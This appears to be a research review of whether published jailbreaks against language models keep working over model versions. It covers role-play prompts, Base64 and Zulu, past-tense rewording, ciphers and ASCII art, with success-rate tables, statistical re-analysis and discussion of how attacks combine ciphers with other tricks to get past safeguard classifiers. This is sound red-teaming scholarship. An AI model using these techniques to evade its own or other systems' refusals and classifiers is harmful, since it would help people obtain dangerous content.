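General model names still make re-testing difficult. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. Between the two tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

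### The encoding and translation attacks in the same tests

Chu and colleagues included three attacks based on encoding or translation: Base64, a combination attack that uses Base64 among other things, and translation into Zulu. Besides the biweekly series, they report one overall success rate for each attack and model:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 38% |
| Base64 | 14% | 49% |
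| Combination attack with Base64 | 31% | 74% |
| Zulu | 79% | 76% |
| AIM, a role-play prompt | 99% | 62% |

The 99% for AIM suggests that the GPT-3.5 figures date from before the switch, which largely ended attacks of that kind.

Chu and colleagues class the three as "obfuscation-based" attacks, along with one that breaks a request into pieces, and report that the switch effectively mitigated most of the group on GPT-3.5. This is limited evidence of a patch, since the two attacks with Base64 had never done better on GPT-3.5 than the plain request. The model probably read Base64 badly, as Wei and colleagues had found. Of the three, only Zulu had a real advantage over the plain request before the switch. Every attack except PAIR declined, so Zulu did too, but Chu and colleagues show the later results only as curves and state no rate for it.

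GPT-4 could read Base64, and there the attacks were effective. But its snapshot did not change during the tests, so they could not show whether a newer GPT-4 would resist better. The researchers did see a slight decline for Base64 and put it down to minor updates that OpenAI had not announced. Chance could also explain it. For a success rate of 49% on 160 independent requests, the standard error is

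√(0.49 × 0.51 / 160) ≈ 0.04

or about four percentage points, so two runs on an unchanged model could easily differ by five points or more.

The JailbreakRadar judge, a GPT-4 model that had to give three separate labels, may also have been too lenient. It agreed with human labels on 95% of the 640 responses that Chu and colleagues checked, but in Huang and colleagues' comparison of judges, it accepted about four times as many responses as the human labellers did. If it was as lenient in the biweekly tests, the rates reported there include many useless answers, and the February drop mainly reflects more frequent refusals by GPT-3.5.

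### Steps or gradual decline?

Results from a series of snapshots can only change in steps, but they can show whether the decline was spread over several releases or came mostly with one. In Shen and colleagues' test of the 55 prompts, 1.4 points of the 58.2-point fall came with the June release and 56.8 with the November release. The February switch also brought a sudden drop, probably because the same change reached people who used the model's general name.

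Takemoto's series looks more gradual, with falls of 11.1 points in June and 14.8 in November. The November fall is smaller than in the other series because a question drops out only when all 24 of its prompts fail. That doesn't explain why the June fall is larger, and 11 points on 390 questions is more than chance would normally produce. Perhaps the stricter judge detected a loss of quality that the other judge missed. Someone relying on one prompt probably saw it stop working suddenly in November, while someone trying two dozen would have seen a slower decline.

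The evidence for gradual change comes mainly from Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They studied JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for prompts that worked and against prompts that failed. From 188 archived copies of the site, dated February to December 2023, they reconstructed the votes on 76 prompts and used net votes as a signal of cumulative success. The popular prompts changed slowly. A detector trained on the first month of their data, which also included prompts from other sites, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They concluded that general-purpose jailbreaks evolve gradually.

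They measured which prompts people liked and did not test the prompts on successive versions of GPT. Votes respond slowly to changes because they accumulate over time, and a user whose favourite prompt stops working may never come back to withdraw a vote. The researchers also filled the gaps between archived copies with straight lines, which makes a sudden change look smoother. Shen and colleagues report that the site stopped updating after May 2023, whereas Piet and colleagues say that its owner maintained it into 2024. If it did stop in May, its votes could hardly reflect the change in November.

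The two findings are compatible if the models changed in steps and the attackers' habits changed slowly. Some evidence suggests that attackers reacted to releases. Shared jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, and Shen and colleagues note that OpenAI updated ChatGPT in those months. The group of prompts closest to the original DAN stopped spreading after October.

The evidence that attacks faded in steps still comes from a few releases of one model. *Do Anything Now*, *Robustness Over Time* and the biweekly tests all come from the same German research centre, CISPA, and Takemoto reused the questions and prompts from *Do Anything Now*. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

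### How far role-play results carry over to transformations

A role-play prompt is easy to recognise because most of its text stays the same whatever the request. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the hand-written prompts averaged 677 tokens (words or parts of words), while the request itself averaged only about 15. A request in Zulu averaged 38 tokens, all of which change with the request. The safeguard that made GPT-3.5 refuse a simple sum would have had no familiar text to detect in a Zulu request.

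A developer could instead train a model to recognise the form of the attack. Base64 is easy to spot, and few people would mind if a chat model declined to answer it. Refusing everything in Zulu, however, would exclude Zulu speakers. A rule that produces ordinary English, such as putting a request in the past tense, is very hard to detect from its form, and blocking it would mean refusing many harmless questions about history. The November collapse is therefore a poor guide to how soon such a rule will stop working.

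Takemoto's rewordings are probably a better comparison, since they were also short and in ordinary English, and they survived the update that stopped the role-play prompts. But they could take a different form at each attempt, whereas a published rule always makes the same kind of change, which gives developers a specific target to train against.

There is little direct evidence on transformations. None of these studies re-tested ASCII art or past-tense rewording, and the Zulu attack on GPT-3.5 is the only transformation they followed from a version where it clearly worked to a later one. The cause of that decline is unclear, because Chu and colleagues do not report sending harmless questions in Zulu to the new version. It may have become better at refusing harmful requests in Zulu, or just worse at answering anything in Zulu.

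## What happened to past-tense rewording?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion published the past-tense attack in July 2024, eight months after the update that stopped most role-play prompts on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 74 of 100 requests reworded in the past tense. Later tests show the attack still works on OpenAI models of that period. It has probably weakened on newer models, but the tests cover few developers and leave out the current models from Anthropic and Google.

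### The 2024 experiment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten categories of harm. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each request in the past tense up to 20 times, at a temperature that made the wording vary, and sent the rewordings to the target model. They used GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a keyword rule as judges. A request counted as a success under a given judge if that judge classified at least one reply as a jailbreak.

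The table gives the share of requests that succeeded. The two o1 models come from a follow-up a few months later.

| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 judge | Past tense, keyword rule | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 73% | 25% |
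| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 68% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 70% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 79% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 77% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 82% | 56% |

The attack worked according to all three judges, but its average ASR over the first eight models was 72% with the GPT-4 judge, 67% with the keyword rule and only 45% with the Llama-3 judge. The past-tense paper's judging instructions proved too lenient when checked against Huang and colleagues' human labels, so the Llama-3 figures may be closer to the truth.

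Part of the gap may also come from the procedure. GPT-4 judged the replies as they came in. If each run ended at the first reply that GPT-4 accepted, Llama-3 did not score replies to the remaining rewordings, and its rates are lower than they would be over a full 20 attempts.

The keyword rule counted 34% of the direct requests to GPT-4o mini as successes, while GPT-4, as the judge, counted 1%. GPT-4o mini was presumably refusing in words that were not on the rule's list.

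Llama-3 8B had the lowest rate, but it was the only model run with an extra instruction encouraging it to refuse. A re-test without that instruction could produce a higher rate on the same model. R2D2, an open model trained to withstand optimised suffixes, had the highest rate according to the GPT-4 judge, so that training evidently did not carry over to a change of tense.

Past-tense rewording succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo according to two of the three judges. The third, a keyword rule, gave a 73% success rate for both models. OpenAI's refusal training had therefore not been fixing this weakness by itself before the attack became public.

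### Easy requests and hard ones

On GPT-4o, the very first rewording succeeded for 57% of the requests. Suppose that every request had the same 57% chance at each attempt. After three attempts, the share of requests with at least one success would be

1 − 0.43^3 ≈ 0.92

and after 20 attempts it would be practically 100%. The measured rate after 20 attempts was only 88%, so the requests must differ a good deal in difficulty. Of the 100 requests, 57 succeeded at once, 31 needed between two and 20 rewordings, and 12 never succeeded.

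Those 12 requests might still succeed with more attempts. A request with a 10% chance of success per attempt will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed up to 100 attempts on a different set of 50 requests, all 50 succeeded on GPT-4o.

A re-test that sends one rewording per request is best compared with the 57%, not the 88%. The 57% is also fairer to compare with the 1% for direct requests, which apparently had one attempt each. Cutting the attempts from 20 to ten would matter much less than cutting them to one, because the success rate often levelled off after about ten.

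The attack's success depended heavily on the topic of the request. For most models, it succeeded on nearly all requests about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions. It did consistently worse on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests on these three topics contain more conspicuous words, which are often sufficient to trigger a refusal in any tense.

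They also noticed that the attack usually did well when the attacker wanted general knowledge but sometimes struggled with very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event. This is probably because a question about how people did something invites an explanation, which is close to what someone asking for instructions wants but is not much like a poem.

### Is it the past tense that matters?

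Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated their past-tense experiment with questions about the future. On most models, these also succeeded far more often than direct requests, but less often than questions about the past. Future-tense questions succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 88% for the past tense, and 5% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 53%.

They offer two hypotheses. The data used for refusal training may contain more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events than about the past, giving models more examples of refusing them. Alternatively, models may treat a question about the future as a sign of harmful plans and a question about the past as harmless history. The experiment cannot distinguish between these, since both predict the same result.

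The control also shows that the past tense explains only part of the effect, and that its share varies by model. On GPT-4o, future-tense questions alone raised the ASR by 60 points, and the past tense added another 27. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly all of the effect depended on the past tense.

A further control, with 20 rewordings of each request as a present-tense question, would have helped isolate the effect of tense. Many of the original requests are commands, so the past-tense rule turns them into questions as well as changing their tense, and the attacker also gets 20 tries. Takemoto's rewordings followed no rule about tense and still worked on most questions. Some of the apparent weakness to the past tense may therefore be a weakness to rewording in general.

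### The follow-up on o1

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. Both models reason before they answer, and OpenAI had trained that reasoning on its usage policies, which it said greatly improved resistance to jailbreaks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran the same attack on both models and found success rates of 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, using GPT-4 as the judge.

With 100 requests, chance could explain the difference between GPT-4o's 88% and o1-preview's 78%. By the Llama-3 judge's scores, the fall was larger, from 65% to 50%. That fits what Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw in the replies. The o1 models refused about as rarely as before but gave less specific answers. Sometimes they explained in general terms how to write an article instead of writing the harmful one, or left the details out of a recipe. Many of these replies would be of limited use to an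 attacker, though the judges counted them as successes.

OpenAI shows users a summary of o1's reasoning. In successful jailbreaks, the summary typically flagged that the request might be harmful, but the model still answered because the question was about history. If the summaries reflect the actual reasoning, this supports the hypothesis that models treat the past as harmless, at least for o1. More examples of refusals would not obviously fix a model that already identifies the potential harm.

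The input filters around the o1 models blocked only 27% of past-tense requests, so 14 or 15 out of 20 rewordings got through on average. The filters could still have stopped the attack on a particular request by blocking every rewording, but the overall success rates are too high for this to have happened often.

### GPT-4o again, a year and a half later

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models turn a published attack into a working program. The researchers check each program by repeating the original test as closely as possible. For past-tense rewording, they used GPT-4o as the target, requests from JailbreakBench and GPT-4 as the judge. The program's attack success rate was 83.9%, compared with 88.0% in the original paper.

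This is a regenerated re-test, and it shows no clear decline. With about 100 requests in each test, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 0.05

so a gap of four percentage points is well within chance.

OpenAI released several snapshots of GPT-4o, and Fang and colleagues' results table gives only the general name. They may have tested the same snapshot that was tested in 2024, in which case the model itself would not have changed. But the result shows that OpenAI had not put an effective filter for this attack around the GPT-4o that Fang and colleagues used.

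Their first version of the program did much worse. It must have scored below 78%, because the past-tense program needed an extra round of repairs, which the system makes only when a program falls more than ten points short of the published rate. Fang and colleagues say that small mismatches in prompt structure or retry rules can lower a success rate considerably. Someone who had run only the first version, without checking it against the published rate, could have mistaken a programming fault for evidence that the jailbreak had been patched.

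Fang and colleagues also compared the repaired program with the original code on three individual requests, according to the slides for their conference talk. Both programs succeeded on the same requests, though the repaired program needed two more rewordings on one of them. Three cases are too few to prove that the programs are equivalent, but the matching results make it less likely that the similar overall rates are a coincidence.

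### Have developers patched it?

The past-tense attack still works on GPT-4o, according to the re-test, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, though some accounts call it largely patched. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks, including past-tense rewording, on ten models. They took requests from AdvBench and used GPT-4o as the judge. Every attack succeeded on at least 50% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The claim is more plausible for GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in that test. Fang and colleagues report an average ASR of 50.9% on GPT-5.1 for a group of five attacks that includes the past tense. It would be easy to take this for the past-tense rate, but two of the other attacks in the group, both variants of a method called JAIL-CON, account for most of it. They scored 94% and 90%. The combined total for the remaining three attacks is therefore

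5 × 50.9 − 94 − 90 = 70.5 percentage points

or an average of 23.5% each. The past tense can have scored no more than about 71% on GPT-5.1, and it reached that only if the other two attacks failed completely. A rate nearer the average would be a large fall from GPT-4o's 84%. The two figures come from different requests and different judges, however, and the average alone would fit anything from a complete patch to a modest improvement.

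AdvBench is also narrow and repetitive. Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LJ-Bench* that it covers only five types of crime and includes more than 20 requests about bombs, some of them nearly identical. A model that has learned to refuse questions about the history of bombs would get credit for that many times over.

Fang and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which was on average the most resistant of the ten models. Half of the 30 attacks never succeeded on it, and only five reached a 20% success rate. Most old attacks had nearly stopped working, although a few newer ones still worked very well. Developers can train a model to refuse past-tense requests. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own tests, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on such refusals was enough to stop the attack.

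Huang and colleagues included past-tense rewording among the 11 attacks they ran on eight GPT models and four Llama models. They report that success rates generally fell from older to newer models within each family. This was a frozen re-test with a single judge, so it is useful evidence about the direction of change.

Their rates are not comparable with those from 2024, even apart from the difference in models. They prepared one attack prompt per question, so the baseline for GPT-4o is the first-attempt rate of 57%. Their judge also accepts only a complete answer to the original question, and a historical account in reply to a request for a tutorial could easily fall short of that.

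The choice of questions also puts the past-tense attack at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues wrote ten questions for each of six categories: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the attack weak on harassment and sexual content, and strong on hacking and fraud, which would both fall under illicit acts here. A past-tense success rate far below 88% in this test could therefore occur even without a patch. Comparing one model with the next in this test is much safer than comparing its results with the original paper's.

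Tseng and colleagues tested past-tense rewording on a larger set of 630 questions about 76 types of crime, based on Californian law and a model criminal code used by many US states. They tested models including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Google's Gemini 1.0 and 1.5. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5 and averaged the ratings. An average of 3 could mean that every response was moderately harmful, or that half were fully harmful and half were refusals, so these scores can't be converted into success rates.

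Across all the attacks, o1 and o3-mini were the most robust of the OpenAI models, though attacks that adapt to refusals still got close to the maximum score on both. Among the Gemini models, 1.5 Pro was the most resistant to non-adaptive attacks, including past-tense rewording. Tseng and colleagues had set 1.5 Pro's adjustable safety filter to block nothing, whereas Gemini 1.0 ran with the filter on, so the improvement probably came from the model itself.

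These results suggest progress between 2024 and early 2025, but the past-tense attack may do worse on the *LJ-Bench* questions regardless of the model. The attack has trouble with very specific requests, and Tseng and colleagues treat a question's length as a sign of how specific it is. The questions in *LJ-Bench* average 19 words, compared with 14 in JailbreakBench.

The attack also extends to image generators. Mukhopadhyay (May 2026) reported in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* that plain past-tense wording succeeded on about 34% of requests, averaged across three generators, and that an adaptive version did considerably better.

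For text, the largest gap in the evidence is on newer Anthropic and Google models. Fang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet but no later Claude model, Tseng and colleagues tested no Gemini model later than 1.5, and Huang and colleagues tested neither company's models. There appears to be no published past-tense re-test on Claude 4 or later, or on Gemini 2 or later. The 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 is not a reliable guide to its successors. Andriushchenko and Flammarion published their code and the jailbreaks they obtained, so it would be straightforward to run both frozen and regenerated re-tests on those models.

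## What happened to ciphers, encodings and ASCII art?

Any chat model can read a question in the past tense, but it has to decode a request in Base64, Morse code or ASCII art before it can answer or refuse. A low attack success rate (ASR) may therefore mean that the model refused the request or that it never understood it. Few re-tests separate the two, so it is less clear how these attacks fared on newer models than how past-tense rewording did.

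### Reading a request and agreeing to answer it

Let d be the share of encoded requests that a model decodes correctly, and c the share of decoded requests that it then answers. If the judge makes no mistakes,

ASR = d × c

A weak model that decodes 10% of the requests and answers 80% of those has an attack success rate (ASR) of 8%. If its successor has the same refusal training and still answers 80% of the requests it decodes, but now decodes 95% of them, the ASR rises to 76%. A third model that decodes every request but answers only 8% also has an ASR of 8%. Although the first and third models have the same ASR, the first will become vulnerable once the developer improves its decoding. The third already decodes every request, so its ASR will rise only if its refusals weaken.

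An encoding's ASR can therefore rise for a generation or two of models before it falls. A developer could also lower the ASR by making a model worse at reading a code. That would count as a patch, but it wouldn't stop attacks that use other codes the model can still read.

### Base64

In 2023, Wei and colleagues measured a rise in Base64's success rate from 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 34% on GPT-4, which also read Base64 better. Chu and colleagues later tested eight models, and Base64 did better than the plain request only on GPT-4. The table gives the success rates for the six models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its last column shows the combination attack that includes Base64.

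| Model | Plain request | Base64 | Combination attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 52% | 15% | 13% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 38% | 2% | 9% |
| PaLM 2 | 47% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 0% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 1% | 21% |

Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's greater capability. Its broad training lets it process encoded text that the other models cannot, which gives attackers another way to jailbreak it.

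Llama 3 either could not read Base64 or rejected anything written in it. It answered 39% of the same requests in plain English, because many of them are fairly harmless, so it should have answered some of the Base64 versions if it had decoded them and judged each on its content. The fall from 11% to zero across the three successive Llama models looks like a patch, but may not be one.

The combination attack succeeded on 15% of requests on Llama 3, up from 6% on Llama 2, which suggests that Llama 3 could read at least some Base64. With 160 requests, chance is unlikely to explain that rise, but it could explain the further rise to 21% on Llama 3.1. Chu and colleagues did not count unintelligible replies separately, so their results cannot show how much refusals contributed to the zero success rate. An attacker would have done better on all three models by asking in plain English.

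Safeguard classifiers have the same decoding problem. Chu and colleagues ran the combination attack's prompts through three successive versions of Llama Guard, Meta's classifier. The first version let through all of them, the second 99% and the third 55%. The third version may have learned to decode Base64 or to recognise something else in the prompts.

### Ciphers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Yuan and colleagues' 2023 study is unusually informative because it measured separately whether the models could read the ciphers and whether they complied with the requests. The researchers took 199 requests from each of 11 areas of a Chinese safety benchmark, translated them into English, and tested both languages on the June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models replied in cipher, a simple program decoded the replies, and GPT-4 judged whether each one was unsafe. On the requests about crime, GPT-4's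 verdicts matched those of human reviewers 96.3% of the time on average.

For the crime requests, people also read 50 replies per cipher and marked a reply valid if it was natural and relevant to the request. A refusal can count as valid, because all the replies to plain requests were marked valid and none of them was unsafe. The valid share is therefore a reasonable estimate of d.

| Form of the crime request | GPT-3.5, valid | GPT-3.5, unsafe | GPT-4, valid | GPT-4, unsafe |
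|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| English, Atbash cipher | 0% | – | 24% | – |
| English, Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| English, Caesar cipher | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| English, ASCII codes | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Chinese, UTF codes | 52% | 39.2% | 98% | 46.2% |
| Chinese, Unicode codes | 72% | 26.6% | 98% | 10.7% |

A dash means the model produced hardly any valid replies. Morse code and Caesar cipher attacks never worked on GPT-3.5, but only because the model could not use either one.

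Dividing the unsafe share by the valid share gives a rough estimate of c, assuming that the judge never marked an invalid reply as unsafe. For the UTF codes, c was about 75% on GPT-3.5 and 47% on GPT-4. It was 37% and 11% for the Unicode codes, and 78% and 68% for the English ASCII codes, though 50 replies are too few to establish that last difference. On crime, then, GPT-4 was no more likely than GPT-3.5 to answer a request it had decoded, and with the Chinese codes it was less likely to. With the Unicode codes, GPT-4 was already like the third model in the example above, because it decoded nearly every request but answered few.

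This does not hold for every topic. Averaged over all 11 areas, the ASCII codes produced unsafe replies 23.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 72.1% on GPT-4, a threefold rise. If the models read the other requests as well as they read those about crime, better reading would explain only about a doubling. In some areas, GPT-4 must also have refused fewer of the requests it could read. For example, it gave unsafe replies to almost all ASCII-coded requests for insults. Perhaps OpenAI had concentrated its refusal training on more serious harms.

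The ciphers also contribute less to the attack's success than its name implies. Yuan and colleagues tested a plain-language version that kept the instructions and examples around the request. On the English crime requests, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 70.9% of the time, about as often as with the best cipher. With the unsafe examples alone, it did so only 1.0% of the time, so much of the effect came from the instructions. If a re-test of the full attack failed today, the model might only have learned to recognise the text around the cipher, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done with role-play prompts in November 2023.

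A search found no re-test of the original cipher prompts on GPT-4's successors. The closest later evidence is *MetaCipher* (2025), which tested 21 ciphers on 12 models, using its own template and the 520 AdvBench requests. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, were much more resistant than the others, except for one from DeepSeek. At least one of the 21 ciphers succeeded on more than 93% of requests to every non-reasoning model, and on 45% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model.

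If the ciphers succeeded independently and equally often on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate p for a single cipher would satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^21 = 0.45

which gives p ≈ 0.03. The real average is probably higher, because the ciphers tended to work on some of the same requests. Even so, the result is compatible with most single ciphers working rarely on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning should make decoding easier, so the lower rates on reasoning models presumably reflect more refusals, though an overall success rate cannot confirm that.

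Newer models can also read ciphers that older ones could not. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues found that invented ciphers, which could not have appeared in the pretraining data, did not work. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives examples of successful cipher attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5.

### ASCII art

Jiang and colleagues built a reading test to go with their attack, ArtPrompt. It has 8,424 pictures of single letters and digits in 234 fonts, and 8,000 pictures of strings of two to four characters. They then attacked five models with 50 requests from AdvBench. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. They also used a keyword rule to count replies that were not refusals.

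The table shows the results when the attack could use any of its fonts. Without ASCII art, the same requests succeeded 6% of the time on Gemini Pro and never on the other four models.

| Model | Single characters recognised | Requests not refused | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 25% | 98% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 14% | 92% | 78% |
| Gemini Pro | 13% | 100% | 76% |
| Claude 2 | 11% | 60% | 52% |
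| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 68% | 20% |

The low scores have different causes. Claude 2 refused 40% of the requests, but most of its other replies were fully harmful. GPT-4 and Llama 2 refused less often, yet most of their replies fell short of the top harmfulness rating. These two models may have misidentified the hidden word, given cautious answers, or refused in words the keyword rule did not list.

The keyword rule was unreliable. For optimised suffixes on GPT-3.5, it counted 30% of the replies as non-refusals, while the GPT-4 judge counted 54% as successful jailbreaks. At least one figure must be wrong, because every successful jailbreak is also a non-refusal.

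*ASCII Attack* (2026), which describes a different attack that hides no words, attributes the 20% on Llama 2 to a limit on what the model can recognise. That fits Llama 2's 1% score on the reading test, but it can't be a general rule, because GPT-4 had the best reading score and the second-lowest ASR. Reading the art helps but isn't essential, since ArtPrompt lets the model infer the hidden word from the rest of the sentence.

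Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of reading directly by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ASCII art. Its recognition of single characters rose from about 10% to 72%. The share of replies with the top harmfulness rating, using a single font, fell from 72% to 64%. They suggest that training on such text could reduce the weakness. But with 50 requests the standard error of the difference is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 50 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 50) ≈ 0.09

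so a fall of eight points could easily be chance. What the experiment does show is that a sevenfold improvement in reading produced no large change in either direction. The simple pattern in which success rises with decoding therefore suits ciphers better than ArtPrompt.

OpenAI's 2023 releases did little to improve how well its models read ASCII art. Between the March and November snapshots, recognition of single characters rose from 10.6% to 13.9% on GPT-3.5 and fell from 24.8% to 22.7% on GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues ran the ArtPrompt attack only on the June snapshots, so their study does not show whether the November update to GPT-3.5, which stopped most role-play prompts, also weakened ArtPrompt.

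A re-test would need to use the same fonts. Across the five models, the average ASR was 52% with the full choice of fonts and 36% with the single best one. It was 38% with a set of fonts that the models found harder, and a different layout of the characters lowered it to 31%. Someone who tried the published attack with other fonts could therefore report a fall of 14 to 21 points on the same models.

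The search found no re-test of ArtPrompt on current models, so it is unknown how long the attack kept working. All five of the original targets are long out of date, yet *ASCII Attack* still cites ArtPrompt's 2024 average success rate of about 52%. *ASCII Attack* also mentions ArtPerception, a newer attack that depends on the model recognising the art, so research on ASCII art has continued, but with new attacks.

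### Why attackers still use ciphers

Franco found that fixed encodings alone almost never worked on two recent Claude models. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues assembled 28 jailbreaks in May 2026 for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, and 19 of them used a cipher. It seems odd that so many attackers would use ciphers if they no longer work.

Part of the answer is where the jailbreaks came from. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, took most of their collection from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Of the 19 ciphers, 11 came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, and three came from expert red-teaming organisations. The catalogue lists at least one technique besides the encoding for 11 of these 14. The other five ciphers came from the papers by Wei and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues,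 and three of those use only an encoding. An encoding that fails by itself can therefore remain in use as part of a larger attack.

The other component may overcome the model's refusals while the cipher hides the request from safeguard classifiers. Anthropic uses such classifiers with its stronger models, and many of the red-teamers were trying to get past them. Franco's result is about an encoding used on its own.

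A jailbreak in the collection may also no longer work. Zhu and colleagues mainly measured how well models answered harmless questions under each jailbreak, and they note that most of the 28 do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology requests, the latest classifier blocked nearly every exchange for most jailbreaks. Some complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of exchanges past it, depending on the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. An automated search method that does not use a cipher did best, getting 92% to 100% through with an accuracy loss below 5%.

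The figures for complex ciphers may overstate their usefulness. When a model misreads the request, its garbled reply contains little for a classifier to block, yet the exchange still counts as having got past the classifier. The decoding problem therefore affects tests of both classifiers and models.

The study also helps to interpret Franco's result, because it shows that the more capable Claude models lose almost no accuracy when harmless questions arrive in Base64 or Morse code. Franco tested later Claude models, which are unlikely to read common encodings worse. If jailbreaks in these encodings fail on the later models, the likely reason is that the model refuses or a classifier blocks the exchange, rather than the old explanation that the model can't read the request.

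### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can also succeed and still produce a bad answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss by comparing a jailbroken model with the same model before it learned to refuse:

Jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy

Accuracy when jailbroken covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals do not affect it. A tax of zero means that the jailbreak does not reduce accuracy, and a tax of 100% means that all the answers are wrong.

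Answers to harmful questions are hard to grade because few people can tell a good bomb design from a bad one. Nikolić and colleagues therefore used mathematics and biology questions with known answers, and used instructions or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 models refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded arithmetic problems to mention harmful things, so that the model's own training would make it refuse. They then compared its jailbroken answers with its answers to similar problems about harmless but unusual things, such as unicorns.

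The study tested eight types of attack, none of them a cipher, and measured the "tax", or the share of a model's normal accuracy lost under attack. Filling the prompt with example conversations had little effect on accuracy, while the adaptive attack PAIR had a tax of up to 92% in mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solves 94% of a set of school problems, so a tax of 91% leaves it solving about 8%. The tax on Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 26%. For most attacks, the tax was similar on Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

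Zhu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about capability. They applied their 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five biology benchmarks and tested five Claude models. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Averaged over the benchmarks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

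Most of Opus 4.6's loss in accuracy came from one benchmark, on planning DNA cloning, where it fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four, the relative loss was between zero and about 6%. The published scores on the cloning benchmark are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that it has only 33 questions, so the loss measured there is less certain than the others.

The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Zhu and colleagues calculate accuracy over every question, counting any that the model could not decode as wrong. Their figure for ciphers therefore includes decoding failures, which the jailbreak tax was not designed to measure. In the replies of three models to the hardest science questions, they found that successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could also decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, so much of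 the improvement from Haiku to Opus comes from better decoding.

The attacks also differ in what they do to the question. A cipher preserves every letter, so a capable enough model can recover the original exactly. When a second model rewrites the prompt, as in PAIR, it may drop or distort a detail, which even a better target model can't recover. This can't be the whole explanation, because Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model in one attack, TAP, not to change the core of the question, and the drop in accuracy on school mathematics was still among the largest.

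The two studies also cover different models. The newest in *The Jailbreak Tax* date from 2024, and its larger and smaller Llama models may differ less than Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 do. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, on harmless questions, and assume that harmful answers would get worse in the same way.

They recommend that developers stop relying on a loss of quality to argue that a model is safe to release. That seems right for the old public encodings. In 2023, an attacker who sent GPT-3.5 a request in Morse code would have got nothing useful back, even if the model had never refused anything. A current Claude model can read the same message almost perfectly, so only its refusals and classifiers can stop the attacker from getting a useful answer.

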